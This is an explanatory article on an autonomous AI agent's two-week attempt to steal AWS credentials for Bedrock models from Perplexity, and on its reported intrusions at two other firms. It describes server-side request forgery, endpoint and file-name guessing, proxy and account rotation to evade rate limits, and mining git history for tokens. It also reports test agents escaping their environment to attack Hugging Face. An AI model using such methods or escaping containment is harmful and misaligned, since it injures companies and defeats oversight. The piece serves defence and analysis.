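# The autonomous AI agent attack on Perplexity in late 2026

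## What happened, and what was the agent looking for?

In late October and early November 2026, an AI agent spent about two weeks trying to steal cloud credentials from Perplexity, an AI search company. An AI agent is a language model, connected to tools, that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. A cloud credential is a key or token that lets its holder use services in someone's cloud account. The agent's operator, the person or group that set its goal and supplied its infrastructure, remains unidentified. The goal was to get credentials that could run two of the newest AI models through Amazon Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) product that offers models from several companies through one interface. Perplexity says that every attempt against it failed. It also found signs that the same attacker had broken into two other companies. *Autonomous AI Agent Spent Two Weeks Attacking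 Perplexity to Steal Cloud Credentials* (Faisal, 2026) refers to them only as Company A and Company B. The attacker reportedly took credentials from both, but none that gave access to the two models.

Most of the coverage appeared between 2 and 4 December, weeks after the attack ended. Le Monde Informatique's *Un agent autonome a tenté de pirater Perplexity pour dérober des identifiants* (2026) dates the activity from 24 October to 8 November and Perplexity's report to 2 December. Europa Press' *Un agente de vigilancia de Perplexity bloquea el ataque de una IA* (2026) gives less exact dates, with the campaign starting between 24 and 28 October and ending with the last throwaway accounts between 6 and 8 November. Perplexity's security team got its first alert on 2 November, the day of the heaviest traffic. According to Antipov (2026), in *Взломщик, который не устаёт и не сдаётся. Perplexity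 столкнулась с автономной кибератакой*, Perplexity warned the other two companies two days later, which gave them four weeks' notice before the public heard about the attack.

### Perplexity, AI agents and penetration testing

Perplexity's best-known product answers questions by retrieving web pages and using a language model to write a response from them. The company also has an agent platform, Perplexity Computer, which it uses in-house to sort security alerts and monitor application logs. Products like these rely heavily on language models, some made by other companies. A PiunikaWeb article (2026) on an unrelated matter describes a proxy through which Perplexity routes all its traffic to Claude, Anthropic's model. Someone who wanted to use expensive models without paying could reasonably expect a company like this to hold useful credentials.

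*AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) defines AI agents as software systems that work on their own to complete tasks directed by humans. A chatbot, by contrast, waits for a new prompt after each answer. To build an agent, someone gives a language model instructions and tools, such as web search, and runs it in a loop. The model outputs a step, a tool carries it out, the result goes back into the model's input, and the loop repeats.

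Attackers automated their work long before language models existed. A scripted scanner runs a list of checks that its author wrote in advance, including any branches. Suppose a web server responds to a request with an error page that mentions an internal tool. The scanner records a failed check and moves on. An agent's language model reads the error page and may look up the tool and try something that no one scripted. Unlike the scanner, it may also misread the page and spend an hour on a tool that isn't there.

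Evidence that the attacker was an AI agent rather than an ordinary script has to come from how the steps follow from one another. Speed is a poor guide because an ordinary script can easily send about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, the figure that most accounts lead with, and an agent can also write and run scripts.

The word "autonomous" can also mislead, because in several widely reported incidents earlier in 2026, agents did things that nobody had asked for. In July, as Tuquero recounts, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they had concluded that the solution to their test was there. In the Perplexity attack, a person or group gave the agent the goal of breaking in, and the agent worked out how to pursue it.

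According to Perplexity, the software that ran the campaign was Cairn, an open-source framework for penetration testing. (Cisco Talos has an unrelated malware-hunting framework called CAIRN.) In a penetration test, a company hires people to break into its systems and report the weaknesses so that it can fix them. The test has to use the methods a real intruder would use. Testers have the client's permission by contract, but the software runs the same without it. Because the tool is open source, anyone can download it and remove whatever safeguards its developers included.

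### How programs prove who they are

A company that uses AWS rents computers, storage and other services from Amazon, and its programs call those services constantly. For each call, AWS needs to establish which account made it and what that account may do. A person would log in with a password and perhaps a code from a phone, but a program uses a credential. The simplest kind is a secret key that stays valid until someone cancels it, and AWS accepts any request correctly signed with that key. Unless the customer has added further restrictions, such as a list of permitted network addresses, AWS treats a request from a thief who has copied the key the same as one from the owner.

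Long-lived keys have to be stored somewhere, so they can be exposed by accident. A programmer might paste one into some code to get a test working, then put the code in a public repository, where anyone can read the key. Deleting the line later may not help, since a repository normally keeps its earlier versions. Perplexity's investigators concluded that the agent had searched for keys exposed in this way. Faisal reports that it went through code repositories and their histories, software packages and container images, and then tested any credentials it found.

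Temporary credentials are the usual remedy, because nobody has to write a secret into the code. The customer gives a server a role, which comes with a list of permitted actions. When a program on that server needs a credential, it requests one from a metadata service at an internal address that outsiders cannot reach directly. The credential expires after a limited time, and the program requests a new one when needed.

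This works as long as only the customer's own programs can send requests from inside the server, but a server that fetches web pages for strangers can break that assumption. If a stranger submits an internal address instead of an ordinary link and the software fails to check it, the server makes the request. The metadata service replies as it would to any program on the machine, and the server may return the credential to the stranger as if it were the content of a web page. This is called server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into making a request for them, often to an internal address. The agent tried this technique on Perplexity's features that fetch external links. All of those attempts failed, as did its efforts to find secrets in cloud storage and to gain higher privileges, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised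 two other companies*.

### What Amazon Bedrock sells, and what one credential is worth

Bedrock rents out the use of AI models. A customer's program sends text to a model and gets text back, and AWS bills the customer. The models stay on Amazon's machines. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the agent was looking for AWS credentials or service tokens that could invoke two latest-generation frontier models through Bedrock. A thief with such a credential could use the models as though a paying customer had sent the requests. Some press accounts describe the target less exactly, as the "keys" of two AI models, which could suggest that the models were at risk of being copied. None of the accounts names the two models.

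Most AWS credentials would have been no use for this. A key carries only the permissions its owner attached to it, so one key might read a single storage folder while another controls a whole account. The operator needed a credential that belonged to an account with access to the right models and included permission to call them. ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026) relates that the agent reportedly obtained AWS credentials at both of the other companies, but Perplexity says that neither intrusion produced the Bedrock access it was after. That would make sense if those credentials lacked the necessary model access or permission.

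This example uses invented figures to show what a suitable key could cost its owner if someone else found it. Suppose a small software firm runs a customer-support assistant on Bedrock. The model charges $10 for every million tokens it writes (a token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word). The assistant writes 5 million tokens a day, so the firm pays $50 a day. Then somebody finds the firm's key in an old code file and uses it to run 20 programs, each generating 50 million tokens a day. Together they generate a billion tokens a day, which costs $10,000. If the firm has set no spending limit and nobody checks the account for three days, it owes $30,000 for the thief's usage. The thief didn't need to break into the firm's servers or steal customer records. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, which means using stolen credentials to run AI models at the account holder's expense.

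A milder version of this happened with one of Perplexity's own products in March 2026, though it was unconnected with the autumn attack. A researcher, Astarabadi, extracted a token from Perplexity Computer and found that it still worked from a personal laptop, outside the isolated environment it was meant for. Astarabadi apparently thought that nobody was paying for the requests. According to PiunikaWeb, Perplexity replied that it billed every request to the user, with a slight delay, and that the session had generated 197 billing events. The company revoked the token as soon as it saw the researcher's post. No theft took place, but requests made with the token were charged to the account behind it wherever they came from. Because of the billing delay, an owner who relies on the bill for warning will learn of a theft only after paying for part of it.

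### Where the public account comes from

Nearly everything known about the attack comes from the report that Perplexity published on its company blog on 2 December. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, gave further technical details in a post on X, which The Hacker News quotes. Other coverage repeats these accounts, sometimes through another outlet, so a number that appears in half a dozen outlets in five languages still has Perplexity as its only source. ThreatRoundup works from an article by the security news site BleepingComputer, and TecStudio's *Perplexity detecta agente de IA que tentou roubar chaves do Bedrock* (2026) works from one by Android Headlines.

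Some retellings also contain errors. Markovic and Le Monde Informatique both equate 48,000 requests in 13 minutes with more than 200 requests a second, but the average is about 62 a second. The Hacker News reports that the rate passed 200 a second at its peak, which is consistent with that average. Europa Press credits Perplexity Computer with blocking the attack, but in the passages Markovic quotes from the company, Perplexity Computer only flagged the activity, while "outbound URL validation and authorization checks blocked every probe". Where the accounts disagree, the ones that quote Perplexity directly are more reliable.

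Perplexity had two kinds of evidence, which deserve different degrees of trust. Its evidence of what happened on its own systems came from its logs, including AWS audit records. These should be good evidence of which requests arrived and how the servers responded, but outsiders have only the company's summary of them. Perplexity also has a commercial interest in the story, since its report prominently features a product it sells. That is a reason to be careful with its claims about the value of AI-assisted defence. It seems a weaker reason to doubt the claim that nothing got through, because a single leaked file could disprove it.

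Perplexity's evidence about the two other companies came from files that the attacker had left open on a server, including the agent's own records of its progress. Perplexity warned that a language model can misread a server's reply and record a success that never happened, and Antipov reports that its specialists could not independently confirm how far the intrusions went. Headlines that simply state that the agent breached two companies therefore overstate the evidence.

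Company A, Company B or Amazon could settle the matter. The first two can check their own systems against what Perplexity told them on 4 November, and Amazon runs the logging service that recorded part of the activity. Neither Company A nor Company B had commented publicly by 3 December, according to ThreatRoundup. The accounts by TecStudio, Europa Press, Antipov, Faisal and ThreatRoundup quote no statement from Amazon or any police force, and cite no forensic investigation by anyone other than Perplexity.

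## What did the agent try against Perplexity, and what stopped it?

The agent tried five methods. It tried to make Perplexity's servers fetch credentials for it, guessed at API addresses, guessed at the names of stored files, sought higher privileges for its accounts, and tried to reach other customers' data. Perplexity says it stopped all of these with two controls, one that checks where its servers may connect and one that checks what each account may do.

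### The timeline

Faisal dates the start of the campaign to 24 to 28 October, when the agent created a handful of throwaway accounts and ran low-volume reconnaissance to learn what features the system had and how it responded. Markovic writes that "the attacker" created the accounts, so it isn't clear whether the agent or a person signed up for them. Neither article describes any activity between 28 October and 2 November.

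On 2 November the traffic jumped to about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, and Perplexity's agent platform flagged it the same day. Two smaller bursts followed on 3 November. By 4 November, the attacker had used about 290 proxy addresses and more than 40 accounts with disposable email addresses. The probing had stopped by 8 November, but neither Faisal nor Markovic explains why. The operator may have given up on Perplexity, or the agent may have run out of things to try.

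The counts in this table are Perplexity's, as Markovic reports them, and the averages follow by division.

| Activity | Requests | Duration | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep on 2 November | about 48,000 | 13 minutes | about 62 a second |
| First burst on 3 November | about 9,300 | 15 minutes | about 10 a second |
| Second burst on 3 November | about 12,700 | 15 minutes | about 14 a second |
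| Guesses at file names (undated) | 3,681 | 14 hours | one every 14 seconds |

Requests briefly peaked at more than 200 a second, which Antipov places during the heaviest scanning. At that rate, the whole sweep would have taken about four minutes.

Together, the sweep and the two bursts came to about 70,000 requests in 43 minutes, out of a campaign that lasted about two weeks. The volume let the agent test many guesses quickly. Nothing in the accounts suggests that it was trying to knock Perplexity offline, and a large website can normally handle 62 requests a second.

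Websites commonly limit how many requests one account or network address can send in a given time. The agent got around these limits by switching accounts and by sending its traffic through proxies, which relay traffic under their own addresses and hide the sender's. According to Faisal, the agent switched whenever it hit a rate limit or Perplexity blocked an address.

If the agent had split the 2 November sweep equally among all 290 proxies, each would have sent about 165 requests, or roughly one every five seconds. That is much harder to tell from normal use than 62 requests a second from one place. The real split is unknown, and the agent may have had fewer proxies during the sweep, since 290 is a running total up to 4 November. Le Monde Informatique reports that the proxies were a mix of cloud servers and residential addresses, which belong to home internet connections. A company that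 blocks residential addresses risks shutting out ordinary customers along with the attacker.

### What the agent tried

The agent's most direct way to get a credential was server-side request forgery. It gave Perplexity's link-fetching features links meant to make the server contact AWS's internal metadata service, which supplies temporary credentials. It also targeted other internal systems. Perplexity could hardly have turned off link-fetching, since its search product depends on retrieving web pages.

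All of these attempts failed, including the ones in which the agent disguised where a link led. Markovic says they were part of the large sweeps but gives no separate count. Even a successful attempt would have helped the operator only if the server's role allowed it to run the two models on Bedrock.

The agent also guessed at addresses in Perplexity's API (application programming interface), the part of a service that other programs communicate with. Each API function has its own address, called an endpoint. For example, one endpoint might return a user's past searches, and another might change the user's password. Anyone can find the endpoints that a public website uses by watching their own browser's traffic. A company may also have staff-only endpoints, or old ones that nobody has removed, and these sometimes have weaker protection.

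During the sweep of 2 November, the agent tried about 28,000 possible addresses. Many of them probably didn't exist, since Faisal describes them as guessed routes and ThreatRoundup as candidates, although TecStudio calls them endpoints. The agent sent 48,000 requests, an average of fewer than two per address, and some of those were link-fetching attempts, so it can't have spent long on most of the addresses.

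None of these accounts gives the number of guesses that hit a real endpoint. That number would help in judging the defence, because only a request to a real endpoint tests whether the server refuses unauthorised users. A request to an address that doesn't exist fails however weak the company's security is. The figure of 28,000 is therefore a better measure of the agent's effort than of the strength of Perplexity's controls.

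The agent guessed at file names much more slowly. Companies that use AWS often keep files in its storage service, Amazon S3. Someone who can't see a list of the files can still request one by name. Guessing can work because programmers tend to give configuration files, which sometimes contain keys, the same few conventional names. Over 14 hours, AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, recorded 3,681 failed lookups for more than 3,300 different names, so the agent tried most of the names only once.

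Markovic reports that the agent opened no private file. The count of failures doesn't establish this, because a log with 3,681 failed lookups could also contain a successful one. The same log should be enough to check the claim, if it covered all of the storage in question. The reported total also doesn't separate lookups that failed because the file didn't exist from those that failed because the requester had no permission to read it.

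The last two kinds of attempt started from the agent's own accounts. On most online services, an ordinary user can see and change only their own things, while an administrator can do much more. Cornelißen (2026), in *CISA warnt vor KI-Angriffsframeworks*, reports that the agent tried to obtain administrator rights. It also tried to access other customers' data. Faisal calls this cross-tenant access, because customers share one system as tenants share a building.

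Perplexity's systems denied both kinds of request, according to Markovic. Neither kind seems to lead directly to a Bedrock credential, but an administrator may be able to see internal settings, and customers sometimes store their own keys in services they use. The press accounts don't say how many attempts there were, so it's hard to tell whether the agent pursued them seriously or tried a few times and moved on.

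### The two controls that held

The control that mattered for server-side request forgery was outbound address validation, which checks where a server is about to connect before allowing the connection. The timing of this check matters. A link normally contains a website's name, and the server has to look up the numerical address for that name before it can connect. The obvious safeguard is to inspect the link when the user submits it and reject it if it leads to an internal address.

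As Cornelißen explains, checking a link before connecting is not enough on its own. The server also has to block internal addresses at the moment it connects, because whoever controls a domain name can change the numerical address behind it. A link can therefore lead somewhere harmless during the first check and somewhere internal a few seconds later. Checking the numerical address the server is about to contact closes this gap, however the link is written. If the first page redirects the server to another, the new connection needs its own check.

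In the passages Markovic quotes, Perplexity names this control but doesn't describe how the company built it. Markovic reports that the agent tried and failed to exploit the gap between the check and the connection, so presumably either Perplexity's validation covered the connection itself or another safeguard did.

The other control was authorization, which determines whether an account is allowed to take a given action. Logging in only establishes which account is making the request. It did not stop the agent, because the agent had dozens of working accounts.

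Suppose a service stores every conversation under a number, and a user asks for conversation 5520. A carelessly written program returns it to anyone who has logged in, so a stranger can read other people's conversations by changing the number. A better program first checks who owns the conversation and refuses the request if it belongs to someone else. Programmers have to include this check at every endpoint, and it is easy to forget because the service works well without it as long as all users are honest.

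The same principle applies to most of what the agent tried with its accounts. If it guessed the address of an endpoint meant for staff, the server would check the account's rights and refuse. If it sent a request that described its account as an administrator's, the server would use its own records instead. AWS does something similar for stored files. The customer decides who may read them, so a stranger who guesses a file's name still can't open it. Cornelißen calls the two controls basic and says many applications lack them.

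Both controls work even if the company can't tell who or what is behind a request. No outsider can reach the metadata service, whether a person, a script or an AI agent sends the link. Users can't open a conversation they don't own, however many ways they ask. Switching to a new account or proxy doesn't help, because the new account has no more rights than the old one.

Rate limits and address blocks are more fragile because they only work if the company can tell that many requests come from the same source, and the agent's switching made that difficult. Faisal includes rate limits among the defences that held. The limits probably slowed the agent and made it lose some accounts, but about 48,000 requests still arrived in 13 minutes. In the statement that Markovic quotes, Perplexity credits only the address validation and the authorization checks with blocking the probes.

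Official advice on similar attacks also treats the methods as familiar. On 30 November, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, its term for software that coordinates AI agents to carry out stages of a cyberattack. In a passage that Cornelißen quotes, CISA wrote that these frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers. Cornelißen adds that they make attacks faster and broader. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* similarly argues that the techniques used in the July intrusion at Hugging Face were not new and that decades-old defensive practices still work well. Sophos sells security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Perplexity's account of the attack on its own systems is consistent with it.

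Speed and breadth still matter, because a check protects only the places where somebody has remembered to put it. If one of a service's 500 endpoints lacks an authorization check, a person with time to test 50 at random has a one in ten chance of finding it, while a sweep of all 500 is certain to reach it. An oversight that might have gone unnoticed for years is much more dangerous when attackers can test every endpoint with little effort. An ordinary script can run such a sweep too, but an AI agent may also guess addresses that aren't on any prepared list.

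## How did Perplexity detect the campaign and find the attacker's server?

Perplexity found the campaign in its application logs, which record incoming requests, typically with the time, account and network address of each. On 2 November, according to Faisal, Perplexity Computer flagged new accounts that were probing the company's API and submitting suspicious links. Within two days, Perplexity had traced the activity to a server the attacker controlled, identified two other targets from the files on it, and warned them.

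The first suspicious account dated from 24 October, nine days before the alert. Perplexity presumably pieced together the earlier part of the timeline from old log entries once it knew what to look for.

### Linking the accounts

The agent used more than 40 accounts, each of which could have passed on its own for a curious or careless new customer. TecStudio explains that Perplexity detected the campaign by connecting many requests that could have looked unrelated, rather than by spotting a single glaring attempt. Punto Informatico's *Perplexity rileva e blocca furto di token con tool AI* reports that the accounts shared network addresses and throwaway mail domains. Cornelißen adds that they shared callback servers, which are outside machines that an attacker sets up to receive replies.

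In an invented example of such linking, what appear to be five people sign up for a service in the same week.

| Account | Mail domain | Network address | Callback server | Failed requests per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | small domain 1 | address 1 | none | 60 |
| Ben | small domain 1 | address 2 | none | 70 |
| Carl | small domain 2 | address 2 | server X | 80 |
| Dina | small domain 3 | address 3 | server X | 50 |
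| Eva | large provider | address 4 | none | 2 |

Suppose the service raises an alarm when an account makes 100 failed requests in an hour. None of the five accounts makes that many. But Ana and Ben share a mail domain, Ben and Carl share a network address, and Carl and Dina both submit links to server X. These links connect all four, even though Ana and Dina share nothing directly. An investigator who treats the four as one visitor sees 260 failed requests an hour, well above the threshold. Eva shares nothing with the others and is probably a real customer.

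A shared feature is stronger evidence that accounts are linked when the feature is rare. If 4,000 of a service's 10,000 new accounts use the same large mail provider, the fact that two accounts both use it doesn't suggest a link. But if only five use an obscure throwaway domain, and four of those are searching for internal addresses, the fifth is worth investigating.

Network addresses can mislead investigators because a genuine customer can share one with an attacker. An office or mobile network may put hundreds of customers behind one address, and some of the agent's proxies were residential. One mistaken match can also connect a whole group of innocent accounts to the attack, so investigators look for similar behaviour as well. According to Punto Informatico, the accounts repeatedly submitted suspicious links, and the attacker created a new account whenever one reached its usage limit,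 up to 6 November. This switch from one account to the next shows up in the timing of log entries. Similarly, according to Nexo Causal's *Perplexity diz que agente de IA autônomo tentou roubar credenciais de nuvem* (2026), forensic investigators of such attacks rely on timing to separate automated attempts from legitimate use.

### What the agent platform did and what people did

Markovic reports that Perplexity Computer escalated the activity to the security team. The company says a dedicated workflow then tracked the campaign for more than five days. If the tracking began on 2 November, it lasted until at least 7 November, a day after the last new accounts appeared and about when the probing stopped.

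According to Perplexity, the platform detected the activity, linked the accounts and drafted changes to make the system harder to attack. Engineers reviewed and deployed those changes. The company's existing controls blocked the activity.

The human review matters because a security fix can cause new problems. A rule that blocks every disposable email domain also turns away customers who use one for privacy. A stricter check on links could stop a search product from reading legitimate pages. The press coverage doesn't describe the changes, so it's hard to say how useful the drafts were or how heavily the engineers had to edit them.

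Perplexity used the platform for security work before the attack. The company introduced Numbat, an open-source tool for monitoring AI agents, in a post on X dated 29 July, which traeai reproduces. Numbat sends its alerts to Perplexity Computer, which analyses them, escalates suspicious behaviour and proposes new detection rules. Fortune (2026) reported that when Hugging Face was attacked in July, it also used AI, a Chinese-built open-source model, to detect the attack and work out its scope.

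### Would ordinary monitoring have done as well?

Perplexity sells the platform that it says caught the attack. The sweep on 2 November was conspicuous enough that a simple rule counting requests from new accounts would probably have raised an alarm at some point without the platform, even with the traffic spread over many proxies. Published security advice also includes measures that don't need a language model. ThreatRoundup advises small businesses to watch for new sign-ups that use disposable email addresses and immediately flood an API. CISA's alert of 30 November, as Cornelißen summarises it, recommends collecting logs centrally and looking for sudden spikes in activity.

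The quiet reconnaissance of 24 to 28 October was harder to detect than the sweep, which brought the first reported alert. That isn't necessarily a failure, because a handful of accounts making a few requests each look much like ordinary customers, and alerting on all such accounts would swamp the security team. But the case therefore offers little evidence that Perplexity Computer detects activity that ordinary rules miss.

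Linking accounts doesn't require AI either, since a database query can list all accounts that share an address or a mail domain. A language model might still save time by choosing which features to compare, recognising what an odd-looking link is for, and writing up the case for the staff. Two days from the first alert to warning two other companies seems fast, but without a comparison it's unclear how much of that speed came from the platform rather than from capable staff and an attacker who left a server open.

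Perplexity could provide the comparison by running its logs from those two weeks through a standard set of monitoring rules and separately through Perplexity Computer. It could then report how soon each raised an alert, how many of the 40-odd accounts each linked, and how many genuine customers each wrongly included. Exact times would also help, since the coverage gives only the date. In a sweep that lasted 13 minutes, an alert after two minutes is far more useful than one after two hours.

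The number of false alarms matters as much as the speed. In describing its own AI security agent, Salesforce says that employees often install software and run scripts that resemble malicious activity, and that too many false alarms make urgent threats easy to miss. Its team tested the agent on historical security cases before relying on it. Elastic, which also sells security software, reports that its AI agents' verdicts on alerts are now 92% correct, up from 60%. It kept the same models and achieved this by giving the agents more background, including staff's reasons for closing similar cases in the previous 30 days.

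A company's figures about its own product call for some caution, but the public coverage doesn't include even a self-reported figure from Perplexity. Accuracy on alerts would also be only part of the answer. A team that gets 1,000 alerts a day and judges 92% of them correctly still makes 80 mistakes a day, and the 92% doesn't account for attacks that never raised an alert.

### How the trail led to the server

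The agent's proxies hid where its requests came from, but not where its links led. Someone testing for server-side request forgery will often submit a link to a machine of their own. If the target's server follows the link, the visit appears in the attacker's records and confirms that the server can be made to fetch things. This can expose the attacker, because the link has to lead to their machine, either directly or through a relay.

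ThreatRoundup reports that some of the probes called back to an external host in this way. According to Nexo Causal, the attacker used this server to prepare attack files and receive responses. Punto Informatico instead reports that many of the requests came from the server. Both could be true, but the callback version fits better with the attacker's otherwise careful use of proxies.

Perplexity must have found the server by 4 November, since it warned the other two companies that day based on files stored there. The attack was still going on, so the team was able to read records of live operations.

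### What was on it

The server had 207 open ports, the numbered entry points through which a computer accepts network connections. An ordinary website needs only one or two. According to Nexo Causal, nearly all of the ports ran small Python web servers, each set up for a particular step of an attack. Twenty-nine of the ports served public directory listings, web pages that show a folder's contents and let visitors open the files. Anyone could open more than 10,000 files this way without a password. Faisal says the files were spread across all 207 ports, but the more detailed reports all give 29.

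Carelessness is the most likely explanation for the exposure. Python includes a basic web server that anyone can start with one command. It's handy for sending a file to another machine, but by default it lists everything in its folder, and those files stay exposed until someone shuts the server down. An agent that starts a new server for each small task and doesn't clean up afterwards could easily leave dozens running. Whether the agent or its operator started these servers isn't known.

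The files included custom scripts, activity logs and workspaces, the folders where the agent kept its material for each attack in progress. Perplexity's own logs contained the requests that reached its systems, but the workspaces showed aspects of the agent's methods that those logs could not. The files also contained the agent's notes on what it had learned and what it planned to try next, and they identified the software as Cairn.

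Perplexity says the central system controlling the agents ran on another machine, which the team did not have access to. The company therefore could not tell from the exposed files how many targets the operator had in total, and described itself only as "one of at least three targets". The files also did not lead the company to name the attacker.

According to the coverage, Perplexity browsed folders on the attacker's server that were open to anyone. The coverage doesn't report that the company broke into any protected part of the server, changed anything there or tried the credentials it found. It also doesn't discuss the legal and ethical questions that reading files on someone else's server can raise, even when the owner is an attacker.

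### The warning to the other two companies

On 4 November, Perplexity told both companies what it had found, although its only evidence was the agent's own records. Waiting for certainty would have made little sense, because a false alarm would take each company some hours of checking, while a delay could give the agent more days to use working credentials to their systems.

The press reports don't say what the warnings contained, whether the companies replied, or how quickly they cancelled the credentials. It is also unclear whether the agent lost access to them as a result. The probing of Perplexity went on for up to four more days.

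Perplexity's public report of 2 December includes technical indicators, such as network addresses and mail domains, that other companies can look for in their own logs. Cornelißen points readers to them, while ThreatRoundup notes that BleepingComputer's article leaves them out, so security teams need the original report. The indicators are a poor way to block future attacks because an attacker can replace an address or a mail domain within minutes. They are more useful for finding past attacks, since a company that finds these traces in its logs from October or November may have been a fourth target.

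## What happened at the other two companies, and how certain is it?

At Company A, the agent reportedly used an old access token to take control of a customer's workspace, then obtained AWS credentials. At Company B, it reportedly got into a demonstration system and copied passwords and keys. Perplexity concluded that neither intrusion gave the attacker the two Bedrock models. The agent almost certainly attacked both companies, because its working files for both were on the exposed server. How far it got is less certain, because much of the evidence is the agent's own notes.

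### Company A: an old token that still worked

The agent got in with an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program act on a user's account without the password. For example, when someone allows a scheduling app to read their online calendar, the calendar service gives the app a token, which the app sends with each request. The token normally covers only what the user agreed to, but if an administrator agrees to broad access, whoever holds the token can do much of what the administrator can.

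Markovic quotes Perplexity as saying that the agent "found a live customer OAuth credential in deleted git history". Markovic takes this to mean that someone had deleted the OAuth token from the current code, but it survived in the older versions kept by Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code.

Cornelißen draws a slightly different lesson, that even deleted history survives as long as forks exist. A fork is a copy of a repository under another account. Suppose a developer pastes a token into some code, and a stranger then forks the repository. Even if the developer later erases the token along with all the older versions, the stranger's copy still contains it. According to Cornelißen, the agent searched more than 4,000 forks.

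On either reading, the token was still valid when the agent found it. If the developer in the example had cancelled the token on Wednesday, every copy would have stopped working. Cornelißen therefore advises companies to replace any credential that has ever been in a repository.

Leaks of this kind are common. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets, including database passwords and API keys, in 1,994 repositories. Apiiro linked them to a single feature of the coding agent Claude Code, which lets users approve a command once and not be asked about it again. Some of the secrets may no longer work, but an attacker may need only one that does. *ИИ больше не нужно учить взламывать. Он сам понимает, где искать пароли* (Antipov, 2026) describes a deleted AWS key that was an easy target for AI for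 the same reason.

The token at Company A belonged to one of its customers, so another organisation may have been harmed. The press accounts don't say whether the customer or Company A leaked it, or whether anyone has told the customer.

The agent reportedly used the token to take administrative control of the customer's workspace on Company A's service. ThreatRoundup adds that exposed credentials gave the agent access to internal systems and AWS credentials. Cornelißen reports that the agent got as far as code execution, meaning it could run its own programs on a machine there.

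None of these accounts explains how the agent got from the workspace to the internal systems, or whose systems they were. If they belonged to the customer, the damage may have stopped there, but if they belonged to Company A, its other customers could have been at risk too. Some online services let a workspace administrator run small programs on the service's own machines. Poor isolation between those programs and the rest of the service could explain how the agent reached the internal systems, but nothing published confirms this.

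### Company B: an open door into a demonstration system

Cornelißen traces the intrusion at Company B to the open management interface of a demonstration environment, a working copy of a product that a company shows to possible customers, usually filled with sample data. Staff use the management interface to change settings, create accounts or start programs. "Open" presumably means that the agent could use it without logging in. If so, the agent had an administrator's powers without having to steal anything.

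Companies tend to guard demonstration systems less carefully because they contain no real customer data, but these systems may need real keys to storage, email or AI models to work. For example, an engineer preparing for a sales meeting might save time by copying the live product's settings, including a real AWS key, and then nobody remembers to shut the system down afterwards. Cornelißen warns that test and demonstration environments with open management interfaces are just as interesting to an agent as live systems.

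ThreatRoundup reports that once inside, the agent set up persistence, a way to return that might be as simple as an extra account. It also reportedly took password stores, AWS keys and Kubernetes secrets. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of computers, and its secrets are the passwords and keys it supplies to those programs.

If this is accurate, Company B would have had to find whatever the agent left behind and replace every credential the demonstration environment held, in addition to closing the management interface.

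### Footholds, credentials and model access

This table lists what the agent reportedly obtained, as Markovic and ThreatRoundup describe it.

| Company | Item | Cloud credential? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Customer's OAuth token | No, it gave access to a workspace in Company A's service |
| A | AWS credentials | Yes |
| B | Password stores | Unclear, depends on the contents |
| B | Kubernetes secrets | Unclear, they can include cloud keys |
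| B | AWS keys | Yes |

The accounts don't say how many credentials of each kind the agent took, or what the AWS ones allowed.

A foothold means an attacker can do something inside a company's systems. The attacker may then be able to copy credentials, but these may have expired or may only give access to something of no interest. Suppose an agent copies 12 AWS keys. Five have expired, four can only read stored files, and three can call Bedrock but belong to an account without access to the two models the attack is aimed at. Even with a foothold and 12 stolen keys, the agent can't run either model.

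Something similar may have happened at both companies, but the coverage is unclear. Punto Informatico reports that the agents found AWS credentials and that their attempts to reach the models were blocked, which suggests that they tried the keys and some defence stopped them. According to Faisal, Perplexity said only that neither intrusion yielded credentials that would have allowed access to the targeted models. The two versions are compatible, because AWS refuses requests made with a key that lacks permission, and a reporter could fairly call that blocking. Punto Informatico also calls the two models Perplexity's own, which looks like a mistake, because the other accounts describe them only as frontier models available through Bedrock.

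Cornelißen goes further than Faisal and writes that the attacker did not reach Bedrock anywhere. Faisal's wording leaves open whether the stolen keys could run other models on Bedrock. The keys might also have let the attacker read files or rent computers at the owner's expense. Company A and Company B could therefore have suffered losses even though the operator didn't get the models.

Perplexity's conclusion about the models also covers only the period up to early November. Its team found the files by 4 November, while the attacks were still going on, and had no access to the machine that controlled the agents. If one of the stolen keys opened the models a week later, the files Perplexity had read wouldn't show it. The agent kept probing Perplexity for up to four more days, which it would have had less reason to do if it already had access to the models. This is only weak evidence that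 it didn't, since the operator may have wanted several sources of access in case one owner noticed.

### How an agent's notes can go wrong

Markovic explains that Cairn stores what the agent learns as "facts" and assigns further work based on them. The name is misleading, because each "fact" is a language model's interpretation of a tool's output.

Suppose an agent requests an administrator page, and the server returns a success code but sends only a login form. The model goes by the code and records that the administrator page is accessible. The next task builds on that note, and a few steps later the summary includes a false claim that the agent has gained administrator access. The early misreading is enough to produce this error, without any fabrication.

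An agent could also record a successful theft when the credentials it took were fake. Some companies plant fake keys that set off an alarm when anyone uses them, and a demonstration environment may be full of made-up passwords. This is a particular problem for the Company B case, where the "password store" could in principle contain only sample data.

A saved copy of a server's reply is better evidence than the agent's description of it, particularly if the reply contains details that a model could not have guessed. Proof that the agent ran programs inside Company A's systems would also make the story about the token more credible, because the agent must have had some working way in. The exposed server held activity logs as well as notes, but the press coverage doesn't make clear which findings rest on raw output and which on the agent's summaries.

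Markovic reports that, by Perplexity's count, the agent's notes listed 37 approaches as dead ends. This makes deliberate or systematic exaggeration less likely, though the agent may still have misjudged its successes.

Perplexity apparently did not test whether the credentials it recovered worked on the other companies' systems. Doing so would have meant using someone else's keys without permission, which is what it was accusing the attacker of. Its restraint was sensible, but it means Perplexity can't confirm that the keys worked.

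The coverage doesn't describe how complete the agent's working files were for either company. With a full record of the agent's tasks, investigators could trace an intrusion step by step and look for steps that didn't fit with the rest.

### "Compromised", "breached" or "targeted"?

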